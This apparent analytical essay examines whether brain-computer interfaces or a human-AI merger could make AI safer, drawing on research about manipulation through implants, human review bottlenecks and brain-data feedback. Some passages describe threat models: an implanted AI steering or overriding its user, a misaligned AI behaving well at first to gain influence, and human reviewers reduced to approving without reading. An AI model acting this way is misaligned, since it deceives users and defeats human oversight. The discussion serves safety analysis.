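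Engineers could restrict the link to a few bits and a small region of the brain, but this would make it less useful and might not be enough. No region of the brain is fully isolated from the rest, and people who have long experience of manipulation through speech have none of hostile signals arriving at their neurons. This worry is plausible, though nobody has tested it. For now, the difficulty of writing anything meaningful into the cortex protects people with implants, but engineers would have to overcome it to achieve a merger in the strict sense. A read-only link would prevent direct takeover, although the AI would still learn a lot about human psychology and Musk would not get his third layer.

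Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe a milder danger that doesn't require a rebellious superintelligence. An implant might move a robotic arm smoothly by detecting its user's conscious intentions and the subconscious signals that precede them. The same access could let the system steer the user's choices towards whatever benefits a third party, within milliseconds and before the user is aware of choosing. Users have no easy way to check how the system interprets their signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues are warning about what could happen, and they stress that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts. But they note that some sleep headbands on sale already monitor EEG and respond with sound, so a crude two-way loop is possible without surgery.

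The paper proposes holding the AI to the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that the law imposes on doctors and lawyers. Developers would build these duties into the system through its training and through what the paper calls a guardian model, and legislation and oversight bodies would support them. A loyal AI would be much safer to connect to a brain, but a developer who can make an AI loyal has already solved the alignment problem for that AI without merging it with anyone.

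Clinical supervision is another protection for medical devices. *Superintelligence Superintimate* discusses implants that adjust their stimulation as a patient's brain moves in and out of a diseased state, always under such supervision. A doctor who is not connected to the device can notice a change in personality that the patient cannot. If nearly everyone merged with similar systems, few unconnected people would be left to notice such changes.

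People could also abuse write access. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could make global totalitarianism more likely, through brain stimulation as well as surveillance. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that without legal safeguards dictatorships would gain "the ultimate mind control device". Erler and Müller add that a criminal could hijack someone's implant. Musk proposed merging partly to stop a tyrant from monopolizing AI, so these dangers count directly against his case.

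### An AI that feels like part of the self

The most ambitious idea is that the AI would no longer be separate from its user. Musk expects its thoughts to feel like the user's own, and told Wait But Why that if AI is linked to the will of a large number of people, its results will be desirable to them "because it would be a function of their will". On this account, the AI would want what the person wants because it would be the person, so there would be no separate AI for the person to override and no signal for the AI to misread.

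The argument draws a conclusion about where thoughts come from based on how they feel. But an AI's suggestion could feel like a person's own idea whether or not it served that person's interests. Suppose a man's implant has a hidden bias towards its manufacturer's products. If a recommendation comes in a separate voice, he can ask who is speaking and why, but he has much less reason to question it if it comes as the thought "I'd like one of those". The feeling of unity that Musk hopes for would therefore remove an ordinary defence against manipulation, unless the AI's influence was already benign.

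Musk's best argument is his comparison with the limbic system and the cortex, which often conflict although neither destroys the other. But niplav finds the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system is not "a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals". As stated, this objection reverses the roles. In Musk's comparison, the AI corresponds to the cortex, the newer and more intelligent part, and people correspond to the limbic system. The comparison's value depends on whether the cortex has separate goals and what happens to the limbic system when the two disagree.

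The cortex and the older parts of the brain mostly cooperate, for reasons that would not carry over to an AI. They evolved in the same bodies, develop together from before birth, and cannot survive without each other. The cortex also learns what to pursue partly from the pleasure and pain that the older parts help to generate. An AI trained in a data centre would already have its objective when it was joined to the brain, and copies of it could keep running after its user died.

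When the cortex acts against the limbic system, it can override even strong drives. A hunger striker feels the hunger as their own and starves anyway. If an AI could override its user's wishes the way the striker's resolve overrides hunger, those wishes would count for very little, and the user might experience the outcome as their own decision. Two unequal systems can therefore share a mind without the weaker one being protected.

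A different design would fit the analogy better. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) starts from a surgeon who lost language and movement after a large stroke. Ordinary BCIs need intact cortex to record from, and much of the surgeon's may be gone. Serruya proposes an auxiliary brain system outside the skull that would connect to the remaining cortex, and suggests it could extend a brain as well as restore one. Nobody has built it. But if an extension began with no goals and learned everything through years of activity in one person's brain, there would be much better reason to expect it to share that person's aims than to expect a finished AI system to do so.

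This is the most promising version of merging as a route to safety, but it would only extend the person's own brain. The powerful AI systems that companies were building would remain separate and as dangerous as before. Somebody would also have to design the extension's learning rule, and a bad rule could give the extension aims that its owner never had. That is the alignment problem again, although possibly an easier form of it.

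### Would a partly human agent share human interests?

Other defenders rely less on the structure of the brain. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the hopeful view that if an AI is part of us, its motives will be tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give people full control of it, but leaves the question open.

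Being part of a body does not guarantee a common interest with it. A tapeworm lives inside its host and depends on it for food, but harms it. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy in cells, descend from free-living bacteria and serve the cell reliably. They cannot leave the cell and are passed from parent to child with the rest of it, so they generally do well only when it does. An AI would resemble mitochondria if it could not be copied, could not run without its user and gained nothing by harming its user. Commercial software has none of these features by default. A company could try to design an AI that had them, but then the safety would come from the design rather than from the connection to a brain, and the company would have to get the design right before connecting anybody.

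Even a merged agent with fully human interests could be dangerous to everyone else, as many people already are. Musk proposes merging so many people that they check one another. He told Wait But Why that a world where everyone comes from Krypton is fine, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality is a problem. Urban adds that AI spread among millions of people would have varied goals, making it harder for anyone to lose control of all of it at once. This is a reasonable argument against a lone tyrant but a weaker one against misaligned AI, because millions of implants might run copies of the same few models. A flaw in one model would then affect all its users at once, and they could hardly act as independent checks on each other.

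Strad also expects merging to happen gradually, as people bring more AI into their lives. A gradual merger would let people try a small change and reverse it if they disliked the results. Doctors raise the dose of a new drug slowly for the same reason. This approach would probably catch many engineering mistakes, such as an implant that made its users irritable.

Gradual merging can catch a misaligned AI only if the fault shows up while the AI's influence is still small, the user remains able to recognize it, and the step can be reversed. Unlike a drug tested at increasing doses, an AI with other goals might have a reason to behave well at first in order to gain more influence. Write access to the brain also threatens the user's judgement, since each change could alter the standards by which the user assesses the next. Someone could be satisfied at every stage and end up with preferences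 that would have horrified them at the start. Gradual merging would be considerably safer if people without implants compared users' behaviour before and after each step, but these tests would not catch an AI that waited until most people had joined before acting on its goals.

### Would the merged being still be the same person?

Schneider has a different objection, that people who merge may not survive it. In the interview with Horgan, she imagines a shop in 2040 that sells Merge, a series of enhancements that move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person needs a working brain to exist, then replacing too much of it with microchips will at some point kill the customer, even though what remains talks and acts like the customer. Schneider calls this "brain drain". If microchips also cannot support consciousness, whatever remains will have no experiences.

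Whether she is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Schneider sets out the main theories in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019). On the psychological continuity theory, people are their memories and overall mental make-up, so they could in principle survive a move to silicon. On brain-based materialism, they are their bodies and brains, so they could not survive it. On the no-self view, there is no self to lose. Many supporters of merging hold a computational form of the continuity theory, often called patternism, in which a person is the brain's pattern of information processing.

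Schneider argues against patternism using an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan succeeds, but Jake is still in the scanner and still dying, while the android leaves to live his life. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so having the pattern is not enough to make someone Jake. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which only the man in the scanner does.

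That argument is strong against copying a mind. It is weaker against a slow merger, where a single body continues and nobody else could claim to be the same person. It is weaker still against an implant that adds to the brain without replacing any of it. The worry about brain drain remains, and nobody knows how much replacement would be too much. Schneider would stick to slow, biological enhancements to be safe.

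Other people's safety depends on the merged agent's values, not on whether the original person survives the merger. Even if the android isn't Jake, it has his memories and character, so his neighbours are in no more danger from it than they were from him. Conversely, someone might survive a merger on every theory of identity and come out of it wanting to rule the world.

If Schneider's fears are correct, people who merge to avoid being displaced by machines would bring about that displacement themselves. The objection also weakens the hope that a merged agent would be safe because it was partly human. This would require a human being to remain in the system with enough influence to keep its aims humane, and each function that moves to the cloud leaves less of that person.

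## Would the human part of a merged system still matter?

People who merge to keep up with AI would need to keep contributing to the systems they join. Once an AI outperforms its human partner at most steps of a task, the partner's involvement slows the work or makes it worse, and competitors gain by reducing that involvement. The limit that a slower or less able human places on a human-AI system's performance is called the human bottleneck. Experiments suggest that it occurs wherever AI is already the stronger party, though people still add something in several kinds of work.

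### Why merged humans might fall behind

In niplav's version of the argument, the weaker half of a merged system limits how well the whole performs. At first the weaker half is the AI, but once the AI passes human ability in most of the skills a task needs, the human becomes the weaker half. The person thinks more slowly, and the AI may come to reason in concepts so unlike human ones that it has to translate them before the person can follow. The pair would still do better than the person alone, but might lose to an AI with no human part.

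Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects the human part to eventually stop mattering. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) considers combining human and AI into a "cyborg" as a way to keep control of AI, and rejects it. He thinks the combination would have advantages while the AI was narrow. But the AI would keep improving and the brain would not, so the human would eventually have nothing of value to offer. The human could then be removed explicitly, as when a company deletes an approval step, or implicitly, by staying connected but no longer affecting what happens. Yampolskiy concedes that genetic enhancement or uploading might let brains keep up, but says that a different species would then have replaced humanity.

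In a 2024 interview described in Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman,' Says AI Expert*, Yampolskiy supported Neuralink's work for disabled people "100%" but expected a merged person to end up as a "biological bottleneck". Even Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, has accepted a version of this view. According to a survey quoted in a comment on niplav's essay, he said in 2001 that such connections would keep pace with AI for only a couple of additional decades.

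### A worked example

Suppose two firms use the same AI to do the same work, and the AI takes 60 seconds per step. One firm has a person review each step for another 30 seconds, bringing the total to 90. The other firm skips the review, so it works 1.5 times as fast.

| Situation | AI's step | Human review | Total with review | Speed advantage of the firm without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 s | 30 s | 90 s | 1.5 times |
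| AI ten times faster | 6 s | 30 s | 36 s | 6 times |
| Same AI, implant halves review time | 6 s | 15 s | 21 s | 3.5 times |
| AI twice as fast again | 3 s | 15 s | 18 s | 6 times |

If the AI's step takes a seconds and the human review takes h, the speed advantage of skipping the review is (a + h) ÷ a, or 1 + h/a, which grows without limit as the AI gets faster. An implant shortens the review only by a fixed factor, so doubling the AI's speed cancels a halving of review time, just as in niplav's argument about supervision. To bring the advantage back to 1.5 after the AI's tenfold gain, the implant would have to cut the review to three seconds, which leaves little time to think.

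The firm that keeps its reviewers could instead let the AI start the next step while a person checks the last one. At the AI's starting speed, this would remove the delay, because a 30-second review fits inside a 60-second step. But the faster AI would finish a step every six seconds, while a reviewer could approve only one every 30. The firm could hire five reviewers, at five times the cost, or check only one step in ten. Checking one in ten would add an average of three seconds per step and bring the advantage back to 1.5, but nobody would review the other nine.

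Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts a similar argument into a formal model. In the model, AI ability grows as e^(kt), where t is time and k is the growth rate. An implant can add any amount of processing power, but any processing that decides whether a person truly consents must happen in the brain. The brain can exchange only a limited amount of information with the machine, which limits the useful gain. If the limit is M times natural ability, the implant keeps its owner level with AI for ln(M) ÷ k years after AI first matches an unaided human. If AI ability doubled every year, an implant that quadrupled a person's capacity would keep its owner level for two years.

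Kitamura assumes the ceiling and the exponential growth, so the model is not evidence for either, though low measured rates of human output make a ceiling plausible. The model is useful because it shows that, beyond the ceiling, the machine would make choices its owner had not really agreed to. Kitamura's solution is to add living brain tissue grown from stem cells, which might change who the person is.

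### When review lowers quality

A slow human reviewer may still be worth having if they catch mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of these errors but also overrules the AI in 5% of the cases where it was right. The review then fixes 10 cases in 100 and spoils 4, a gain of 6. If a better AI is wrong in only 4% of cases, the same reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. The review then fixes 2 cases in 100 and spoils 4.8, a loss of 2.8.

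Human judgment has already lost most of its value in teams of people and computers playing chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at choosing which program to trust in which position. For some years such teams could beat a program playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is much more likely to be making a mistake than correcting one.

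Chess might be a special case because it has a fixed goal and exact rules. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence from other tasks. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

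That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments used AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, as AI improves, the team will gradually fall short of the AI alone on more tasks.

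The same researchers have since repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As before, human-AI teams did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers, and is too imprecise to show that the shortfall has grown since the first review.

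### How people lose the AI's advantage

Doctors often fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart scans with and without AI. The AI identified all 100 cases of severe narrowing of the aortic valve, but the cardiologists did not diagnose the condition more often with its help. They did work faster, agree with one another more and refer more patients for further tests.

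People also follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong readings that they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

An ideal human partner would defer to the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how much this could improve accuracy. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small model by late 2026 standards. The AI scored 68.9%, and the majority answer of the human participants scored 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing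 the right source would have scored about 78%. Their method, which chose between the two based on how confident each was, scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone.

The method failed mainly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. They were not significantly better at catching the AI's errors. Experts might have done better than these online participants, though the medical trials are not encouraging.

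Software development shows how a person can stay in the process but have little effect on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes AI agents that produce work faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. Their users face so many requests for permission that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that prolonged use weakens the skills a reviewer needs. The bottleneck would then get worse both because the AI improves and because the reviewer becomes less capable. The paper argues for a position and some of its evidence is self-reported, but the habit of approving without reading is what Yampolskiy's implicit removal would look like.

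### Where people still add something

AI can help people a lot even when it would do better alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 62.3% of the time without AI and 74.6% with it. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found the largest gains among doctors with the least expertise. Non-specialists' stroke treatment decisions went from 60% correct to 85%, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. A hospital with few specialists has good reason to want such a system. But the results also suggest that a person's own skill matters less once everyone has the AI, so merging may do little to keep a person valuable.

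Some human–AI teams do beat both people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were the most accurate. Doctors and AI models make different kinds of mistakes, so combining their answers cancels out some of the errors. This is good evidence that a weaker partner can still be useful, though its usefulness depends on its judgement being independent.

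*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically what happens when that independence is missing. Suppose a doctor who starts with no view either way reads a scan and is 80% sure of a tumour, and an AI reading the same scan is also 80% sure. If both rely on the same shadow, the doctor should stay at about 80%. A doctor who treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence will multiply the two odds of 4 to 1, get 16 to 1, and become 94% sure. In the model, someone who correctly allows for the overlap never does worse with the AI than either would alone, but someone who doesn't can do worse than the AI alone, or even worse than they would without its help. A more capable AI can then make the team less accurate.

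All these experiments used screens, and an implant might have different effects. It might let users sense how sure the AI is without having to read an explanation. That would help only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, which it was not in Xu and colleagues' study. An implant might also make people more likely to follow bad advice. One known remedy, listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the recommendation. People could hardly do that if the AI's thoughts felt like their own, as Musk hopes they will. Designers could delay the AI's suggestions, but the delay would use up the time the implant was meant to save.

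A clear division of labour is more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison doesn't establish that the division caused the improvement. People would most naturally keep the job of deciding what the work is for. An AI may know far more about mortgages than a couple does, but it is up to the couple whether they would rather have a garden or a short commute. niplav mentions a version of this in which people with implants do a system's long-term planning and leave the short-term planning to AI.

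Decisions about goals also take little time. If a person spends ten minutes setting the aim of a project and the AI then completes 1,000 steps of six seconds each, the project takes 110 minutes instead of 100. A rival with no human involvement would be only 1.1 times faster, and would gain nothing if its AI pursued the wrong aim. An implant would add little here, because someone who needs ten minutes to decide what they want can type the answer. Even if it halved the ten minutes, including the thinking, it would shorten the project by less than 5%. Implants would save the most time in step-by-step work, where the human is most likely to be a bottleneck, and the least in setting goals, where there is the best reason to keep a human involved.

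Firms may also keep people because mistakes are expensive. A review that costs a dollar per case is worth paying for if it catches one $10,000 error in every thousand cases, however slow it is. Competition would then favour the firm with reviewers, provided that they catch the errors and that the firm without reviewers has to pay for the errors it makes.

The law also gives people a role. The EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, including the power to override them, and European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. These rules can keep a person in a system that would run faster without one, and they stop competitors within the EU from gaining an advantage by removing that person. But they cannot ensure that the person has much influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment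 in which people who saw an algorithm's score anchored on it and made decisions no more accurate than before. A firm that needs a human only to satisfy the law has little reason to pay for a careful one, and even less reason to pay for an implant.

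## Can brain interfaces help alignment without a merger?

A brain-computer interface might make AI safer even if the AI remained a separate system. Developers could use recordings of brain activity to teach AI systems what people value, though tests of this have produced only modest gains on simple tasks and none on moral judgement. Implants could also make alignment researchers better at their work, but nobody has built the implants this would require, ones that improve healthy people's thinking.

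### Three uses for brain data

Developers already train AI systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system learns to give answers that the second model rates highly. The ratings show what people prefer but reveal little about why. Long, who distinguished this use of BCIs from enhancement and merger, suggests three ways to add brain recordings to this training, most of which came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

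One approach is to train AI to imitate human thought as well as human language. A language model learns to predict what a person will write, and Long proposes that it also predict some of the brain activity behind the writing. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to come back in a week because the symptoms look mild, or because the clinic is full. A model that learned the sentence but guessed the wrong reason would give bad advice when the clinic was quieter.

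Brain data could also provide richer signals of approval. Some alignment proposals have a person judge a debate between two AI systems, or approve an AI's actions one at a time. A yes or no conveys very little, but a brain recording might show that the judge found an argument convincing and also slightly disturbing. People would struggle to report fifteen such reactions at once.

The third use is learning people's values. Different values can explain the same behaviour. For example, someone may give to charity out of compassion or to impress a colleague. Brain data might rule out some of these explanations. Long admits that it is hard to say more without a good theory of how the brain represents values.

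In their roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) compare this kind of training to process supervision, which rewards a model for correct steps as well as a correct answer. Process supervision has improved mathematical reasoning in language models. They expect brain data to help most with skills that people cannot explain, such as avoiding a car accident, and with states of mind that people may hide, such as malice.

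### Tying a signal to a feeling

Brain recordings measure voltage or blood flow, so researchers have to work out which patterns mean disapproval. They can match the patterns to people's own reports, but the decoder will then learn any self-deception in those reports. They can also use events they have already judged good or bad, such as a robot dropping a block, in which case the decoder learns to reproduce the researchers' judgments.

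Either way, a decoder adds something new only when developers use it beyond the cases it was trained on. Suppose it was trained to detect disapproval in people who had no reason to lie. It might then detect disapproval that an employee is hiding from a manager. But the developers could not confirm the result by asking the employee, and asking people was their only check during training.

### Would cheaper feedback do as well?

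Hubinger asked how much meaningful data a person with a BCI would produce in 30 minutes, compared with someone typing. Mineault and colleagues collected information rates that allow a rough answer. At 10 bits per second, ordinary behaviour yields 18,000 bits in half an hour. The best text decoder using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in a large scanner, would yield about 12,500. A headband using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow with infrared light, would yield about 140, or one yes-or-no answer every 13 seconds. At the rates implanted electrodes have reached, they would yield about 24,000, but they require surgery. All these rates come from tasks such as spelling and sorting images, so a recording might contain useful information that the rates don't count.

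Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting in two situations: when behaviour cannot reveal the information, or when recordings provide more bits per dollar. The second condition is hard to meet. If an hour of fMRI cost $500 and an hour of a rater's time cost $20, the scanner would provide about 50 bits per dollar and the rater 1,800. AE Studio, a software consultancy that worked on BCIs before it turned to alignment, similarly says that in what it calls reinforcement learning from neural feedback, the better signal has to be worth the cost of extracting it.

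Developers are far from exhausting cheaper sources of feedback. They could ask for ratings from 1 to 10, or record facial expressions, pupil size and skin conductance. Long found that the AI safety researchers he spoke to knew of no work using even these bodily signals, partly because language was cheaper to study and looked more promising. Mineault and colleagues describe vision models that learned, without any brain scans, from people's judgements of which images are most alike. The models then learned new categories from fewer examples and coped better with unfamiliar images.

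### What experiments with brain data have found

The clearest gains so far are in speech models. Researchers record people's brain activity with fMRI as they listen to stories, then adjust a speech model so that its internal activity predicts those recordings better. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), this made the model's final layers carry more information about meaning and less about sound, and it improved predictions for people whose recordings weren't used in training. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) combined data from several listeners, which cut the fMRI data needed to a fifth and improved the match with brain activity by up to 50%. The models also did better on tasks that involve meaning. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that training on fMRI also improves predictions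 of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which track activity much faster than fMRI can.

Researchers in this field call the match between a model and a brain "brain alignment", which is different from alignment in the safety sense. A model could process speech much as a listener does and still pursue a harmful objective.

The experiment closest to Long's proposal found no benefit from brain data. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four language models on fMRI recordings of people judging how immoral various actions were, on a written test of everyday moral judgement, or on both. The best run of one model, RoBERTa-large, scored 91.8% on the test after training on the written examples alone and 91.4% after training on both. The models' internal activity also didn't match the recordings significantly better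 after training. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.271 to 0.273. The models were small, with at most 864 million parameters, and the researchers thought they had too little brain data. The result doesn't rule out the idea, but the idea still lacks support in moral judgement, where it would matter most.

Other researchers have used brain signals to train agents that act. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues used fNIRS to measure blood flow in the brains of 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games. The researchers then used a decoder to predict from this data whether the agent was performing well. Its average F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 67%, when chance was 50%. For people whose data was not used in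 training, the score was between 44% and 54%. Calibrating the decoder with a fifth of a new person's data raised this to between 52% and 57%, so a headband that works for any wearer is still some way off.

A follow-up used the decoder to train a simulated robot to pick up a block and place it. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, worked with earlier recordings from 21 people. The robot learns a score for each action, which estimates how well things will go if it takes that action. The decoder's verdict changes the score to

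β × (x + cμ)

where x is the robot's own score, μ is the typical score for an action the decoder considers good or bad, c is the decoder's confidence, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose x is 2, c is 0.7 and β is 1. If μ is 3 for good actions and 1 for bad ones, the new score is 4.1 when the decoder sees approval and 2.7 when it doesn't.

Robots trained this way learned consistently faster than robots given the same data without the brain signal. The gain shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder's output, which suggests the output caused it. Applying the signal to the robot's reward instead made almost no difference. The signal helped only early in training.

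However, the robot may not have learned much about what the 21 people thought. The researchers trained the decoder to recognize good actions using labels from near-optimal control programs, and they say these labels may not reflect the participants' own judgement. For alignment, people's judgement matters most when no such program exists. The experiment also didn't compare the headband with a cheaper method, such as asking people to press a button when the robot made a mistake.

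### Making alignment researchers more capable

BCIs could also help alignment by enhancing the minds of the people who study AI systems. This was AE Studio's original plan, which it began in 2016. As it came to expect powerful AI sooner, it expanded its technical work on alignment and began building a team for it. It still proposes using advanced AI to speed up BCI research, then using BCIs to enhance alignment researchers. It argues that making people more capable is less risky than making AI more capable, although it concedes that bad actors would benefit too.

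The slow development of neurotechnology is a serious problem. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that 16 specialists ranked six ways neurotechnology might help alignment, including enhancement and reward signals from the brain. They judged the most useful approaches to be the slowest and least feasible. These were quick opinions from a two-hour meeting, but they are consistent with the slow progress of implants so far.

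A BCI may also be a poor way to make people more intelligent. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) compares ways to produce people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He thinks it will take people like this to solve alignment. He dismisses ordinary BCIs as "weaksauce" because nobody knows what a computer should calculate to help neurons think. He considers connecting distant parts of the brain to each other more promising, since the neurons could learn to use the new links themselves.

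| Method | What it might add | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering (choosing or editing an embryo's genes) | About 50 IQ points | Making cells that develop normally; the child must grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At most 30–45 IQ points | Reaching the cells; damage to DNA |
| Electrodes linking areas of one brain | Possibly a major gain | Over a million connections needed, under 10,000 available; electrodes kill neurons |
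| Electrodes linking two brains | Some benefits of a larger brain | Unclear whether it would improve problem-solving |
| Simulating a brain on a computer | Faster thought that can be copied | Poorly understood neurons; altered values; could become dangerous AI itself |

Benson-Tilsen favours germline engineering. Existing genetic scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35 (√0.12). Using a cautious correlation of one-third, he calculates that raising an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations would raise its IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that the relationship holds far beyond the observed range. Even if it does, a child born in 2030 would only be 20 in 2050. *FAQ*, a reply to the objection that this is too late, argues that nobody should be confident of human-level AI within a decade or two, and that other strong methods of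 raising intelligence aren't obviously faster.

### Would AI developers gain just as much?

People who build more powerful AI could use the same enhancements as alignment researchers. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If enhancement doubles everyone's speed, dangerous AI will arrive in five years and alignment will still take 10. If only alignment researchers become three times as fast, they will finish in under seven years, about three years before dangerous AI arrives. Equal enhancement could still help if AI progress depended mainly on the supply of computer chips and alignment depended mainly on ideas, because faster thinking would then speed up alignment more than AI progress.

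In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) gives several reasons to expect a benefit even without restrictions. Safe AI is a narrower target than dangerous AI, so it needs more good ideas. It may also have to work the first time, which makes understanding more valuable relative to trial and error. Smarter developers would be more likely to notice that their work was dangerous, and a world with many more brilliant scientists would need AI less for curing diseases. The argument about developers is the weakest, since intelligent people can also find better excuses for what they want to do. Benson-Tilsen collects arguments for the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

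Restricting enhancement to alignment researchers would answer the objection more directly, but it would be hard to enforce. Participants in the 2023 workshop considered keeping the technology confidential, but noted that investors might insist on access or other companies might develop it independently. Restriction also conflicts with another of Benson-Tilsen's arguments, that widely available enhancement would help the majority who oppose dangerous AI to control the few who build it.

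### Choosing which neurotechnologies come first

Cvitkovic's *Cause Area* proposes differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing tools before others. For AI safety, one candidate would be a scanner that can read moral judgements but not alter them. Another is reliable lie detection, which would let companies sell powerful chips only to customers whose promises of safe use they had verified.

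Cvitkovic estimates that neurotechnologies take about 30 years, give or take 20, to go from a first human demonstration to wide use. A tool for AI safety could be ready sooner, perhaps in 10 to 20 years with a concerted effort, because it might need only a few users. In 2022 the world spent roughly $4 billion on neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs. Neuralink was the only effort Cvitkovic found that said it aimed to put beneficial tools first, and its goal of merging people with AI is disputed. Cvitkovic recommends inexpensive first steps, such as better forecasts and a shared pool of patents that would stop one company from controlling the field.

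It is hard to tell in advance which tools will reduce risk. Cvitkovic acknowledges that a better understanding of the brain could give AI developers ideas for more powerful algorithms. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) develops this worry from a 2024 paper by Bain and McCay. The spread of BCIs would produce far more brain data, which neuroscientists could use to build better models of the brain. AI developers could then copy the brain's ability to learn from few examples using little energy. Frontier AI would become cheap enough for many more companies and countries to build, and governments would have many more developers to regulate.

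Each step is uncertain. Today's neural networks borrowed a rough idea from neuroscience, but more realistic artificial neurons have not yet worked better. Large companies could also use any new method and, with more money, might stay ahead. Their lead would not remove the danger, because the concern is how many groups can build a system above some dangerous level, regardless of who has the best one. On the other hand, Bain and colleagues leave open whether AI modelled on the brain would be safer, as Mineault and colleagues hope.

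The worry applies most strongly to consumer headsets that collect data from millions of people. Research on values could use much less data, since Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few volunteers for tens or hundreds of hours each. But those recordings would show people reasoning and making decisions in unusual detail, so a developer looking for better algorithms would want them too.

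## When does competition push people to adopt what they would rather nobody had?

Even if merging did nothing for alignment, people might merge because their rivals had. Competition can push people to adopt something they would all prefer nobody had. This happens when the thing's drawbacks outweigh its benefits alone, but not its benefits plus the advantage it gives over rivals. Whether this would happen with brain implants depends on how much of their value would come from outdoing other people, and on whether people would still compete mainly with each other.

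### Positional goods

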